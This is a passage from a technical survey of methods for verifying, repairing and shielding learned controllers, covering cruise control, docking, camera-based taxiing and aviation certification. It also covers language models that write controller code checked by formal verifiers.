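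*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple cruise control where the losing set is known. The lead car drives at constant speed, and the controller can change the closing speed v at up to 100 metres per second squared, far more than real brakes can. A collision is unavoidable if the gap is at most v²/200, by the braking-distance formula in the earlier cruise-control invariant. At a closing speed of 40 metres per second, that gap is 8 metres.

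If the losing set is known, checking one step at a time is enough, because an action is safe if it doesn't lead into that set. For most systems nobody knows the set, and for sufficiently general hybrid systems no algorithm can compute it exactly. Kresse and colleagues' method, ReachECO, can start with only the unsafe states and find parts of the set as it runs.

### Controllers trained by gradient and deployed as logic

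ReachECO repairs controllers that divide the state space into finitely many boxes, called policy cells, and take a single action throughout each cell. Its experiments use differentiable weightless controllers, which Kresse and Lampert designed to run as small digital circuits (*Differentiable Weightless Controllers*, 2025).

The first stage of such a controller turns each sensor reading into bits by comparing it with a list of thresholds. With thresholds at 10, 20 and 30 metres, a gap of 25 metres becomes 1, 1, 0. The bits then pass through layers of small lookup tables. Each table reads six bits and returns the one bit stored for that combination, so it has 64 entries. The controller then counts the ones in each group of output bits, and a final table converts each count into a command.

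These lookups have no useful gradient, so during training Kresse and Lampert compute actions with the discrete lookups but use a substitute gradient that combines the contributions of all the addresses in a table. They also learn which bits feed each table, using the straight-through method that others use for rounding, and after training they keep only the circuit.

On four of five simulated robot tasks, including a humanoid, these controllers earned about as much reward as ordinary networks, so discrete logic does not always reduce performance. On the fifth, a running robot called HalfCheetah, their median reward was 7,500, compared with 11,500 for the networks.

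The flat steps that make gradients useless also make verification easier, because all states between the same thresholds produce the same bits and hence the same action. The cruise controllers have 81 thresholds for each of two state variables, which gives 82 × 82 = 6,724 cells. A verifier can read the exact action for each cell from the circuit and has to over-approximate only the motion of the plant.

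### Searching backwards for the mistake

ReachECO begins with the usual forward reachability analysis, including bounds on the motion between control steps. After each step, it splits the new boxes along the cell boundaries, so that every box has a single action.

A box fails if the motion from it may touch an unsafe state or end in a known part of the losing set. ReachECO then looks for a different action that makes the next step safe. If it finds none, it goes back to the box one step earlier and looks for two safe steps in a row, then three, and so on.

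Suppose a cruise controller coasts at a closing speed of 40 metres per second. With a control step of a tenth of a second, the gap falls from 9 metres to 5, then to 1, and then the cars collide. If only the collision itself is known to be unsafe, the search proceeds as follows:

| Gap where the search intervenes | Safe steps required | Result of full braking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1 | collision in the first step |
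| 5 m | 2 | gap of 1.5 m, then collision |
| 9 m | 3 | gaps of 5.5 m, 3 m and 1.5 m |

The mistake was to coast at 9 metres, two steps before the analysis found a failing state. The search can also add a box to the known losing set once it has shown that every available action from that box leads into the set. At a gap of 1 metre, for example, every action ends in a collision. Later searches can stop when they reach one of these boxes.

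With boxes instead of single states, an action may lead to several new boxes, and each needs its own safe continuation. ReachECO stores all the continuations it finds, because a choice that works for one failing box may conflict with the choice another needs. For example, two boxes can lie in the same cell, where one requires a car to steer left and the other right, but the repaired controller can have only one action per cell.

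A constraint solver therefore considers all the stored continuations together. It looks for a solution that assigns one action to each cell and satisfies every constraint, and it searches within a time limit for the solution closest to the original controller. If no solution exists, ReachECO goes further back from the conflicting boxes to find an earlier correction.

After each repair, forward analysis resumes from the earliest step the change could affect. It stops at the chosen horizon, or earlier if every state reachable at one step was already reachable at the step before. The earlier step's set of reachable states is then an invariant, so the controller is safe indefinitely.

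The finished repair is a small circuit beside the original one. For each changed cell, it checks the threshold bits that identify the cell and adds a stored correction to the controller's output. The correction is exactly zero everywhere else. The controller is not retrained, so a repair in one cell cannot alter the action in another.

### Cruise control, docking and a car

For cruise control, Kresse and colleagues trained five controllers, each with a different random seed. Each controller collided in 12 to 33 per cent of its 1,000 simulated runs. ReachECO repaired all five and proved that they stay safe indefinitely from a set of starting states. That set covered about 96 per cent of the safe states in which the gap was below 100 metres and shrinking. The average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, since collisions carry a large penalty.

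The comparison includes two retraining loops that use the known losing set. One retrains the same circuit controllers, and the other retrains an ordinary ReLU network with Teuber and colleagues' verifier. Both train on the failing states, labelled with full braking, and 100,000 safe examples from the original controller. The comparison also includes STLGym, which continues reinforcement learning with a reward for keeping a large gap, and REASSURE, which adds small patch networks to a ReLU network.

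| Method | Losing set given | Proved safe | Seconds | States with a changed action (%) | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | yes | yes | 2 | 8.2 | 0.036 |
| Retrained circuit | yes | yes | 25 | 96.9 | 0.324 |
| Retrained ReLU network | yes | yes | 1,760 | 47.8 | 0.036 |
| REASSURE | yes | not checked | 88 | 1.2 | 0.003 |
| ReachECO, full braking only | no | yes | 19 | 12.6 | 0.057 |
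| STLGym | no | no | 47 | 41.4 | 0.151 |

The last column gives the average change over all states on an action scale from −1 to 1. Retraining the circuit changed its actions in almost every state. The retrained ReLU network compares better with ReachECO than its share of changed states suggests, because that share counts any change above a millionth. Its average change was as small as ReachECO's. REASSURE made the smallest change, partly because its network was safer to begin with, but the verifier could not handle the patched network. STLGym's results varied widely between runs, and none of its controllers avoided every collision in simulation.

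Even without the losing set, ReachECO had some help in this test because Kresse and colleagues restricted it to full braking. With 11 possible actions, it could handle gaps up to 30 metres but not 100 metres, where searches must look at least 11 steps ahead. At 30 metres, verification and repair took an average of 163 seconds when ReachECO did not learn the losing set, 29 seconds when it did, and 3 seconds when it had the exact set from the start.

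The docking task comes from the yearly competition between verification tools, where no entry in 2025 could verify it for the full set of starting states. Kresse and colleagues trained three circuit controllers of their own instead of repairing the competition's network. ReachECO proved that all three obey the speed limit until they dock. The proofs cover more than 850 control steps, compared with 40 in the competition. Each proof, including any repair, took between 15 minutes and just over an hour.

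Of the three docking controllers, one needed no change and another needed new actions in only five cells. The third failed in about a quarter of simulated runs from the starting set and needed changes in 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. But these changes required about 6,400 extra lookup tables, which almost doubled the size of the circuit.

The car controller has to drive past two obstacles. It didn't fail in 1,000 simulated runs, but the forward analysis found a possible violation at the third step. ReachECO repaired it in 42 seconds by changing the steering in 39 of 40,000 cells, and the repaired controller passed. Some of these cells were in regions that the simulated runs almost never entered. The original controller may have had a rare fault there, or the boxes may have been too large to prove it safe. The experiment doesn't show which, and 1,000 runs without failure are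 compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent.

### What the theorems assume

Kresse and colleagues prove three theorems about ReachECO. The first is soundness, meaning that any controller the method returns is safe for the stated horizon. This assumes that the computed boxes contain every state the plant can reach, including between control steps, and that the method rechecks every step a repair could affect.

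The second is termination, which the retraining loop lacks. Termination requires a finite number of cells, actions and time steps, and a solver that always finds a joint solution if one exists. Each failure then rules out at least the current controller, and only finitely many others remain, so the search eventually ends, though it may take a long time. Even if the only options in each of 6,724 cells are to keep the old action or brake fully, there are 2⁶⁷²⁴ possible controllers.

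The completeness theorem guarantees that ReachECO finds a safe controller whenever the same box analysis could prove some choice of actions safe. The theorem assumes that the search tries every action, which Kresse and colleagues call largely aspirational. A weaker version assumes only that the search tries the actions of one controller that the analysis could prove safe. So a safe controller may still exist when ReachECO returns "unknown", either because the search did not try the necessary actions or because the box analysis cannot prove the controller safe.

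The three test systems have only two or four state variables, and Kresse and colleagues name higher dimensions as the most important open challenge. Searches over many steps take a lot of computation, and each plant needed its own method for bounding the motion between control steps. None of the systems includes hand-written code with modes like those of VerticalCAS. ReachECO needs no gradient, so such code would not stall it as it stalls training, but each branch could add more boxes to track.

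### Language models that write the controller

A controller can also be ordinary code written by a language model, a neural network trained on text. The model can then use the verifier's error messages directly as instructions for writing the next version. Zheng and colleagues similarly recommend that language models assist and that other tools check their output wherever correctness has a formal definition.

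In *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built such a loop for controllers written in Java. Their system, FORGE, translates the code into formal models and passes them to three verifiers. One checks individual functions against their contracts, one checks the behaviour of the whole state machine, and one proves invariants and the absence of deadlock. FORGE turns each failure into a correction request.

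The experiments with FORGE covered a small ground robot, a robot that searches for chemical leaks, and an underwater vehicle's safety controller, which has four modes and 13 transitions between them. All 15 runs, five per system, produced code that passed every check, while none of 30 attempts without feedback did. When the model received compiler errors but no feedback from the verifiers, every run failed verification, which is good evidence that the verifiers' feedback made the difference. But the largest programs have only about 600 lines, the code must use a restricted subset of Java, and the proofs cover the controller's logic but not the vehicle's motion through the water.

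The result also depends on who writes the specification. In *Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes both a robot's task code and the specification that a solver checks it against. The full method, which also lets the robot explore to find missing information, raised task success by 46.2 per cent over an earlier approach. But the solver does not check requirements that the model leaves out of the specification.

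*From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a proof can also miss what matters when people choose which properties to prove. The researchers had a language model write Python controllers for hot steel rolling, where a slab passes repeatedly between rollers until it is thin enough. Feedback from a simulator guided the search, and a separate audit checked the resulting programs. Z3, an automatic solver for logical formulas, proved key safety properties for all 174 of them.

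The best program scored 55.5 in the simulator, compared with 41.0 for a simple hand-written controller. But it exceeded the force or torque limits 13 times in 81 test scenarios, against four for the hand-written controller, because the audited properties cover the commands and not the forces they produce. It also stalled under unfamiliar operating conditions, and none of the proved properties rule out stalling. Siboni and colleagues conclude that a specification must also require the controller to make progress.

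## Guarding a learned controller with verified code

A shield checks each of a learned controller's actions while the system runs and leaves the controller itself unchanged, whereas repair changes the controller before deployment. The shield computes the states that a proposed action could lead to. If they all lie inside a proven invariant, it passes the action to the plant. Otherwise, a simple verified controller chooses the action for that step.

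### A rule that holds for any network

REVEL, a training method that Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020) presented in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, uses this rule:

h(s) = f(s) if P#(s, f(s)) ⊆ φ, and g(s) otherwise

Here s is the current state, f is the network, g is the simple controller and φ is the invariant. P#(s, a) is the set of all states the plant could reach in one step from s under action a. The combined controller h uses the network's action only if every possible next state lies in φ.

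A verifier must first prove that φ contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that g never leads out of φ. It then follows by induction that the system never leaves φ, and so never reaches an unsafe state. The system starts in φ. Whenever it is in φ, an action from the network that passes the check keeps it there. If the action fails the check, g acts instead and also keeps the system in φ.

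This argument assumes nothing about f. The network could be untrained, or return random numbers, and the system would still be safe. This matters because networks are much harder to verify than simple code. Anderson and colleagues report that the best tools of the time could not verify any of their benchmark networks within half an hour.

For cruise control, φ can be the earlier invariant 2B·p ≥ v², with g as full braking at B = 5 metres per second squared. Suppose the lead car's speed is constant, the gap p is 10.5 metres and the closing speed v is 10 metres per second. As in the earlier example, coasting at this speed requires a gap of 11 metres, so the shield applies full braking. The same calculation shows that braking at about 2.5 metres per second squared or more would keep the car inside the invariant.

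### The shield is a branch too

Commands are expressed as accelerations, so full braking is −5. If the network proposes −1 or −1.1 in this state, the car receives −5. The executed command stays at −5 until the proposal reaches about −2.5, where the command jumps to −2.5. The pathwise gradient is zero for every proposal that the shield rejects, so it doesn't push the network toward harder braking.

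The shield removes the need to verify the network but brings back the original learning problem. REVEL uses an approximate gradient, computed only from the steps where the network acted. Under simplifying assumptions, including a cost that is convex in the controller, Anderson and colleagues prove that the resulting error grows in proportion to how often the shield intervenes. Learning therefore suffers most under a cautious shield, which intervenes often, and an engineer who writes the shield before training has good reason to make it cautious.

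### Updating the network, then the shield

REVEL improves the shield as the network learns. It starts with a hand-written g and a proof that g is safe, then repeats three steps:

1. Train a network f to imitate g.
2. Improve f by reinforcement learning while g and φ guard it. Neither changes during this step, so every intermediate controller is safe.
3. Project the combined controller onto a class of symbolic controllers that a verifier can handle. This means finding a new g that behaves as much like the combination as possible, together with an invariant that proves it safe.

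The symbolic controllers are piecewise linear. Linear conditions divide the state space into regions, and in each region the command is a linear function of the state. To refine such a controller, REVEL splits a region in two and fits a separate linear rule to the network's behaviour in each half. It keeps the split if the new controller imitates the network better.

Each linear rule must also stay safe while it is being fitted. REVEL finds a box of coefficients around the current ones and proves by abstract interpretation that every rule in the box is safe. It then takes a gradient step towards the network's behaviour, moves the coefficients back into the box if they have left it, and computes a new box. REVEL uses gradients only to adjust the coefficients within a region and sets the boundaries between regions by trial and error, so it never needs a derivative across a branch.

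Anderson and colleagues tested REVEL on ten control problems and computed five new shields in each training run. They compared it with DDPG, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that received a penalty for violations, and with CPO, an algorithm designed to limit violations during training. These are six of the ten problems:

| Problem | Violations per run, DDPG | Violations per run, CPO | REVEL, network updates (seconds) | REVEL, shield updates (seconds) |
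|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 4 | 673 | 1,097 | 56 |
| Pendulum | 92 | 9,906 | 1,292 | 113 |
| Car on a noisy road | 1,130 | 8,526 | 962 | 12,793 |
| The same in two dimensions | 107 | 0 | 935 | 25,514 |
| Robot with an obstacle in its path | 96 | 119 | 4,365 | 21,661 |
| Car racing around an obstacle | 4,956 | 22 | 4,361 | 15,892 |

REVEL's proofs rule out violations only for a fixed number of steps from any state in φ, because the benchmarks use time-limited properties. The proofs also rely on a worst-case model of each plant that Anderson and colleagues built by hand from linear pieces.

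Enforcing safety reduced performance only slightly. REVEL did about as well as DDPG or better on seven of the ten problems. It beat CPO on four and was slightly worse on two. It also beat a version of itself with a fixed shield on four problems, two of them by a wide margin. In cruise control, where the goal is to follow closely, the fixed shield made the car slow down earliest. REVEL's car closed the gap faster and braked later without crashing, while the cars trained with DDPG and CPO hit the lead car.

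The shields added computing time. On eight of the ten problems, updating them took between 74 and 97 per cent of the total. For the noisy road in two dimensions, shield updates took seven hours and network updates took 16 minutes. Cruise control and the pendulum have simpler safety properties, so their shield updates took less than two minutes.

### Replace, restrict or project

Full braking is a crude correction when braking at 2.5 would be enough. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys 47 studies and distinguishes three kinds of correction. Replacement, which REVEL uses, substitutes a safe action that need not be close to the proposed one. Masking limits the controller to safe actions before it chooses. Projection executes the safe action closest to the proposed one.

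Masking is simplest when there are only a few actions. Suppose a controller brakes with probability 0.2, coasts with probability 0.5 and accelerates with probability 0.3. At a gap of 11.2 metres and a closing speed of 10, braking and coasting are safe but accelerating at 2 is not. The mask removes accelerating and rescales the probabilities of braking and coasting to 0.29 and 0.71. Gradients still reach the scores of these two actions. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that masked agents in a grid world with lava tiles earned high rewards early with few violations. An unmasked agent also reached a reasonable reward but caused violations throughout training.

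For continuous commands, a mask has to squeeze the whole range of commands into the safe part. One version is the ray mask, which Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025) analyse in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It moves each command towards the centre of the safe set. At the gap of 10.5 metres, safe commands run from −5 to about −2.5, and their centre is about −3.7. If the car can accelerate at up to 2, the mask compresses everything between −3.7 and 2 into the range from −3.7 to −2.5. A proposal of −1 then has these results:

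| Correction | Executed command | Slope with respect to the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement with full braking | −5 | 0 |
| Projection to the nearest safe command | −2.5 | 0 |
| Ray mask | −3.1 | 0.22 |

Only the ray mask lets the gradient through here, but it also changes commands that were already safe. For example, −3 becomes about −3.6. Walter and colleagues therefore propose a curved version that changes safe commands less.

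### Projection as a layer of the network

Control barrier functions are a common way to define the safe set for projection. Such a function m gives each state a safety margin, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter requires

dm/dt ≥ −α·m

so the margin may shrink, but only at a rate that goes to zero as the margin does. For cruise control, m can be the gap minus the braking distance, p − v²/(2B). In the example, m is 0.5 metres and the condition on the command a becomes

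a ≤ −5 + 0.25α

The filter requires braking at 2.5 or more with α = 10, and at 4.75 or more with α = 1. Both settings are safe, but the second is much more cautious.

This condition is linear in a, as it is for any plant whose motion depends linearly on the command. Finding the nearest safe command is then a quadratic programme, an optimisation problem that solvers handle quickly. Krasowski and colleagues point out that finding the function m is harder, especially when obstacles move.

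An optimisation layer makes this projection the last layer of the network and differentiates its solution with respect to the proposal. Projection removes the jump that replacement causes but leaves the flat stretch. If the car also steers and the condition limits only braking, the layer passes on the full gradient for steering and none for braking. More generally, it keeps the part of the gradient that runs along the edge of the safe set and removes the part at right angles to the edge, which is the direction an unsafe proposal must move to become safe. Walter and colleagues prove that this happens when the safe set is a zonotope. To correct it, they add the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions to the training loss. For a proposal of −1 and an executed command of −2.5, this term has a slope of 3 times its weight and pushes the proposal down towards −2.5.

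The alternative is to treat the shield as part of the system being controlled. The learner then trains only on its proposed actions and the rewards that follow, so the shield needs no derivative. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) prove that the two arrangements produce identical updates for an algorithm that draws its actions at random and learns only how good each state is.

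The arrangements differ for controllers that return a single action. These usually learn from a critic, a second network that predicts the long-term reward of each action. If the shield is part of the plant, a perfect critic would give the same value to all proposals that lead to the same executed action. A real critic's errors can leave a nonzero gradient across those proposals, whereas the gradient through an optimisation layer is exactly zero. In the experiments, treating the shield as part of the plant worked clearly better on three of four tasks, and some runs with the layer did not converge. After Markgraf and colleagues added penalties for corrected actions to both arrangements, the better of two versions with the layer always matched or beat treating the shield as part of the plant, but it took 3 to 12 times as long to compute.

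Krasowski and colleagues tested five learning algorithms on a pendulum and a simplified quadrotor, with ten random seeds each. All the shielded controllers were safe throughout, and replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones gave the highest reward on average. With projection, small numerical errors left the solver without a solution, and few safe actions tended to remain for the next step. Adding a penalty for each intervention improved results further.

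In both of these tasks, the best action is usually a safe one. In Markgraf and colleagues' navigation task, where the shortest route passes close to obstacles, penalties slightly reduced the performance of the algorithm with random actions. So no single correction is best for every task, but a penalty for interventions is easy to try first.

### Computing the condition an action must meet

REVEL needs a model of the plant before training starts. SPICE, which Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig (2022) describe in *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions*, learns one instead. It then computes which actions are safe by working backwards from the safety requirement.

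A weakest precondition is the least restrictive condition on a program's input that guarantees a given condition on its output. If a program returns x + 1 and the result must be positive, the weakest precondition is x > −1. For code with a branch, we work backwards along each path and keep the path's guard as part of the condition. In the small program from earlier, the x + 10 path is safe only if x ≤ −9, which never happens, and the x − 5 path is safe if x ≤ 6, which always holds. The weakest precondition is therefore the second path's guard, y > 1, which a shield can enforce by replacing any other value of y with 2.

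In SPICE, the program is the learned model of the plant. At each control step, the method approximates this model near the current state by a linear function with an error bound. It then works backwards through five time steps to get linear conditions on the next five actions. A quadratic programme finds a safe sequence whose first action is as close as possible to the network's proposal. The system executes that first action and repeats the calculation at the next step.

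Anderson and colleagues illustrate this with a car that must not exceed a speed of 1. Its speed is 0.9, an acceleration a adds 0.1a per step, and noise adds at most 0.01. For two steps, the conditions are

0.91 + 0.1a₀ ≤ 1 and 0.92 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ ≤ 1

If the network proposes a₀ = 1, they give 0.8 as the corrected action. That is right if the second acceleration cannot be negative, but if the car may slow down slightly in the second step, 0.9 is also safe.

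If the safe region has several pieces, such as the space on either side of an obstacle, the number of possible combinations of pieces across the five steps could become very large. SPICE avoids this by requiring the system to stay in the same piece for all five steps, and it solves one quadratic programme per piece. This rules out some safe sequences but never allows one that is unsafe under the model.

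The guarantee is only probabilistic, because the learned model can be wrong. If the model's error exceeds its bound with probability at most δ at each step, the system is safe after i steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁱ. For δ = 0.001 and five steps, that is 99.5 per cent. The guarantee also doesn't cover the first round of data collection, when there is no model yet.

The tests used the same ten problems as REVEL. The comparison was with CPO and with CSC-MBPO, a version of SPICE in which a neural network predicts whether an action is safe. These are the violations during training on six of the problems:

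| Problem | CPO | CSC-MBPO | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 684 | 137 | 286 |
| Mountain car | 2,374 | 2,389 | 6 |
| Robot with an obstacle to one side | 708 | 124 | 2 |
| Robot with an obstacle in its path | 5,592 | 1,773 | 1,861 |
| Pendulum | 1,933 | 2,610 | 1,211 |
| Car racing around an obstacle | 2,047 | 1,047 | 1,169 |

On average, SPICE had 89 per cent fewer violations than CPO and 73 per cent fewer than CSC-MBPO, and its rewards were close to CPO's on most problems. But the advantage over CSC-MBPO comes almost entirely from two problems, the mountain car and the obstacle to one side. Without them, the average reduction is only about 8 per cent. SPICE still had safety violations during training on eight of the ten problems.

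If SPICE looks only one step ahead, the system can get into a state from which no safe action exists. A longer horizon makes this less likely, but the model's errors accumulate with each step, and if the horizon is very long, no sequence of actions appears safe. SPICE then has to fall back on a basic controller without a guarantee. A horizon of five steps worked well on most problems.

### The price of not verifying the network

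A shield's main advantage is that the network can be any size, because only the simple controller has to be verified and the shield then checks one step of the plant at a time. Controllers with a Lyapunov certificate, by contrast, had eight neurons per hidden layer. A proven envelope such as the one for VerticalCAS could also serve as a shield, and would block every faulty advisory that Teuber and colleagues found, without retraining.

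How much a shield reduces performance depends on how much it forbids. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a shield need not reduce performance in the long run. If it prevents every violation and restricts the controller no more than necessary, training with it converges to the best safe controller, provided the learning algorithm would converge without it. But such a shield requires the exact losing set, which is unknown for most systems. Practical shields forbid more than necessary, and *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that they can force a safe but inferior choice.

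Loosening a shield during training can temporarily lower the controller's reward. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which updates the shield from a learned model, this happened after the first update and lasted until the controller adapted.

A controller trained behind a safety filter may also come to rely on it, as *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) measured this with three agents moving among four obstacles. Once the filter was removed, controllers trained with a common algorithm called SAC collided in 98.3 per cent of episodes, while those trained with another algorithm, IQL, collided in 8 per cent. An extra training step that transfers the filter's behaviour to the controller eliminated collisions in this test, but with 16 agents, 2 to 13 per cent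 of episodes still ended in a collision.

Adding a shield only after training is risky because, as Walter and colleagues point out, the controller may have learned to depend on actions that the shield forbids, without ever learning a safe alternative. In their tests on a pendulum, a quadrotor and a household energy system, training with a shield matched or beat training without one. The safest course is to use the same shield in training and operation. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) does this, and its controllers learn to avoid unnecessary overrides. However, its filter is a learned network, so it gives no proof of safety.

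A shield's guarantee also depends on the accuracy of its plant model. In the cruise-control example, the model sets braking deceleration at 5 metres per second squared. If worn brakes deliver only 4, the car needs 12.5 metres to eliminate a closing speed of 10 metres per second, but the shield would still allow it to coast at a gap of 11 metres.

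## What a proof leaves out, and what aviation and road transport accept as evidence

A safety proof assumes that the plant behaves as its model does. Worn brakes make that assumption false, and the controller can then fail even though every step of the proof is correct. A proof also makes assumptions about the set of starting states, the stated property, the sensors, the arithmetic, the timing and the code that actually runs.

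### Events outside the statement

The cruise-control proof covers only gentle braking by the lead car, with a command of −2. Under that condition, even a following car that holds its speed keeps the required distance. If the lead car makes an emergency stop, with a command of −8, the same following car breaks the distance rule after about 3.3 seconds.

The starting set is easier to monitor, because the system can check whether its state lies in the set before handing control to the network. If the set changes after deployment, somebody has to extend the proof. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) adapts a safety certificate, a function whose values separate the starting states from the unsafe ones, to a new starting set. The method checks the certificate only on a grid of states, but requires a margin at each grid point.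 For example, if the checked value changes by at most 2 per unit of distance and no state is more than 0.1 from a grid point, a margin of 0.2 at every grid point covers all the states in between.

A network can also have a fault that a proof of one property does not reveal. Cofer (2023) reports the results of checking a Boeing collision-avoidance network with Marabou, a network verifier. When both aircraft fly in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, the network always turns its own aircraft away, as intended. But when an intruder is approaching and already at the minimum distance, the network does not turn its aircraft away.

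### When the camera is wrong

Many of the proofs in earlier sections assume that the controller reads the true state. A camera gives only an image, and another network has to estimate the state from it. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) measures how much estimation error a proof can tolerate.

Their first test is an aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second. A network looks at images from a camera on the wing and estimates the distance p from the centreline, in metres, and the heading error h, in radians. The controller then sets the turn rate to

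tan(−0.013p − 0.44h)

The aircraft starts on the centreline and must stay within 10 metres of it for 20 seconds.

A steady error in the network's heading estimate makes the aircraft settle away from the centreline. The aircraft stops turning when 0.013p + 0.44h = 0, where p and h are the network's estimates of position and heading. A steady heading error of 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees, therefore leaves it about 3.4 metres off the centreline, and an error of 0.3 radians leaves it 10.2 metres off, which is outside the limit.

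Lin and colleagues use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to look for the worst errors. This method puts a grid over the state space and works backwards in time from the failure states. For each grid point, it computes the smallest safety margin that any sequence of permitted errors can produce. If the margin is positive, the state is safe.

The method needs limits on the errors, but nobody knows the largest error a camera network can make. Lin and colleagues therefore ran the network on images from a flight simulator and chose limits that contain a given share, called the coverage, of the observed errors. The controller is provably safe at coverages up to 99.68 per cent. At 99.7 per cent, some sequence of errors within the limits takes the aircraft off the runway, although controllers with other gains in place of 0.013 and 0.44 remain safe.

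Random simulation is a poor substitute for this analysis. In a second test, a rover drives between obstacles in the dark, and its position error can grow by up to 0.1 metres per second in each direction until it turns on its headlights. Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs from every grid point, with random errors. The estimated set of unsafe states stopped changing after a tenth of the runs, but it still missed many states that the exact analysis found. The dangerous errors push the rover the same way for several seconds, and random errors tend to cancel out instead.

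The grid also gives tighter results than tools that propagate sets. In a simplified rover task, the tool NNV 2.0 computed an unsafe region 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as the grid's. But with 100 points per variable, a grid has a million points for three variables and would have 10²⁴ for the 12 variables of a quadrotor.

### From a bound to a probability

The taxiing proof holds if every error stays within the limits, but with 99.68 per cent coverage, about one observed error in 310 fell outside them. Suppose the camera delivers ten readings a second, or 200 in a 20-second run, and each reading's error has a 0.9968 probability of staying within the limits. If the errors are independent, the probability that all 200 do so is 0.9968²⁰⁰, or about 53 per cent. Without independence, that probability is guaranteed only to be at least 1 − 200 × 0.0032, or 36 per cent.

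The risk is probably far lower than these figures suggest, because a single bad reading turns the aircraft only slightly. But the proof does not cover runs with such readings. It shows that a run is safe if the errors stay within the limits, and a statistical estimate gives the probability that they do. The combined result is therefore also a probability, and can't be stronger than that estimate.

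Conformal prediction is a common way to guarantee such limits. An engineer collects, say, 999 errors and takes the tenth largest as the limit. The next error then has at least a 99 per cent chance of staying within that limit, whatever the shape of the distribution, provided it arises under the same conditions as the first 999. If all the errors were collected in clear weather, the guarantee does not apply in fog. Zheng and colleagues suggest writing such bounds into the interface between the perception network and the code that uses its output, together with assumptions about sensor quality, delay and operating conditions. When an assumption fails, the perception component should report "unknown" instead of a confident estimate.

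Random disturbances to the plant have the same effect. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) trains a network to imitate a controller that plans several steps ahead and tolerates small errors. If the network's error stays within the permitted limit throughout the run, the original controller's safety guarantee also applies to the network. If the disturbances are random, the guarantee holds only with a certain probability.

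### Arithmetic, timing and the code that runs

Verifiers usually treat a network as a formula over real numbers, but computers round. A 32-bit floating-point number near 100 million can only be a multiple of 8, so adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. The order of operations depends on the compiler and the processor, so the same network can return different results on different machines. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) shows that an attacker can use this to build a network that behaves well in one computing environment and badly in another, and that a verifier that doesn't account for the environment will miss the bad behavior.

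Rounding can also break a property when no attacker is involved. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of the ReLU, never decreases as its input grows, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that the 32-bit version of the function sometimes does.

Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, measured the total effect for two networks intended for helicopters. One of them estimates the aircraft's weight. They began with the accuracy that the designers required and worked out how far the installed version could differ from the trained one without violating it. The trained network explained 84.1 per cent of the variation in the test data and the requirement was 83 per cent, so each output could differ by at most 0.008. They then compared the outputs on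 4,288 test inputs:

| Version of the weight estimator | Largest difference | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, on an embedded processor | 0.0000007 | yes |
| 16-bit integers, on a server | 0.0004 | yes |
| Standard 16-bit floating point, on a server | 0.003 | yes |
| 32-bit format cut to 16 bits, on a server | 0.02 | no |
| 12-bit integers, on a server | 0.02 | no |

The 32-bit version on the embedded processor differed by about one ten-thousandth of the permitted amount. This is good evidence that careful compilation preserves a network's accuracy, but the test covered only sampled inputs. Valot and colleagues leave a proof of the largest possible difference to future work.

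When a controller's command goes straight to the plant, a verifier can treat such a difference as another small disturbance, but a guard can turn it into a large one. In the small program from earlier, the code computes x − 5 if the network's output y exceeds 1 and x + 10 otherwise. Suppose that at x = 5 the trained network returns 1.0000003 and the installed version returns 0.9999996. The result jumps from 0 to 15, far above the permitted 1. Training that balances safety against accuracy tends to leave outputs just past the guard, where such jumps can happen. Proving that y always exceeds 1.001 would leave ample room for rounding.

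Timing errors can do similar damage. In the cruise control example, the shield allows a car closing at 10 metres per second to coast at a gap of 11 metres, because the gap at the next decision will be 10 metres, just enough to brake. If that decision comes a tenth of a second late, only 9 metres remain, and even with full braking the car hits the one ahead at about 3 metres per second.

### How aviation is fitting in machine learning

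Aviation assigns each function a design assurance level according to how serious a failure would be, and higher levels require more evidence. Level A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, level C is for major effects, and level D is for minor ones.

For conventional software, this evidence includes tracing the code to written requirements and showing that tests exercise all of it. Neither works well for a neural network. Its weights do not correspond to individual requirements. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can exercise the whole network, because every input involves all the neurons to some degree.

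If an exact specification exists, engineers can check the network against all of it. Christensen and colleagues do this for VerticalCAS and a related system for turns, whose specifications are lookup tables. They run the network on every entry and store the entries it gets wrong in a smaller table. In operation, the code checks the smaller table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry there. In the best designs, the network is right on at least 97 per cent of the entries. The combined system fits into current avionics and agrees with the full table at every grid point.

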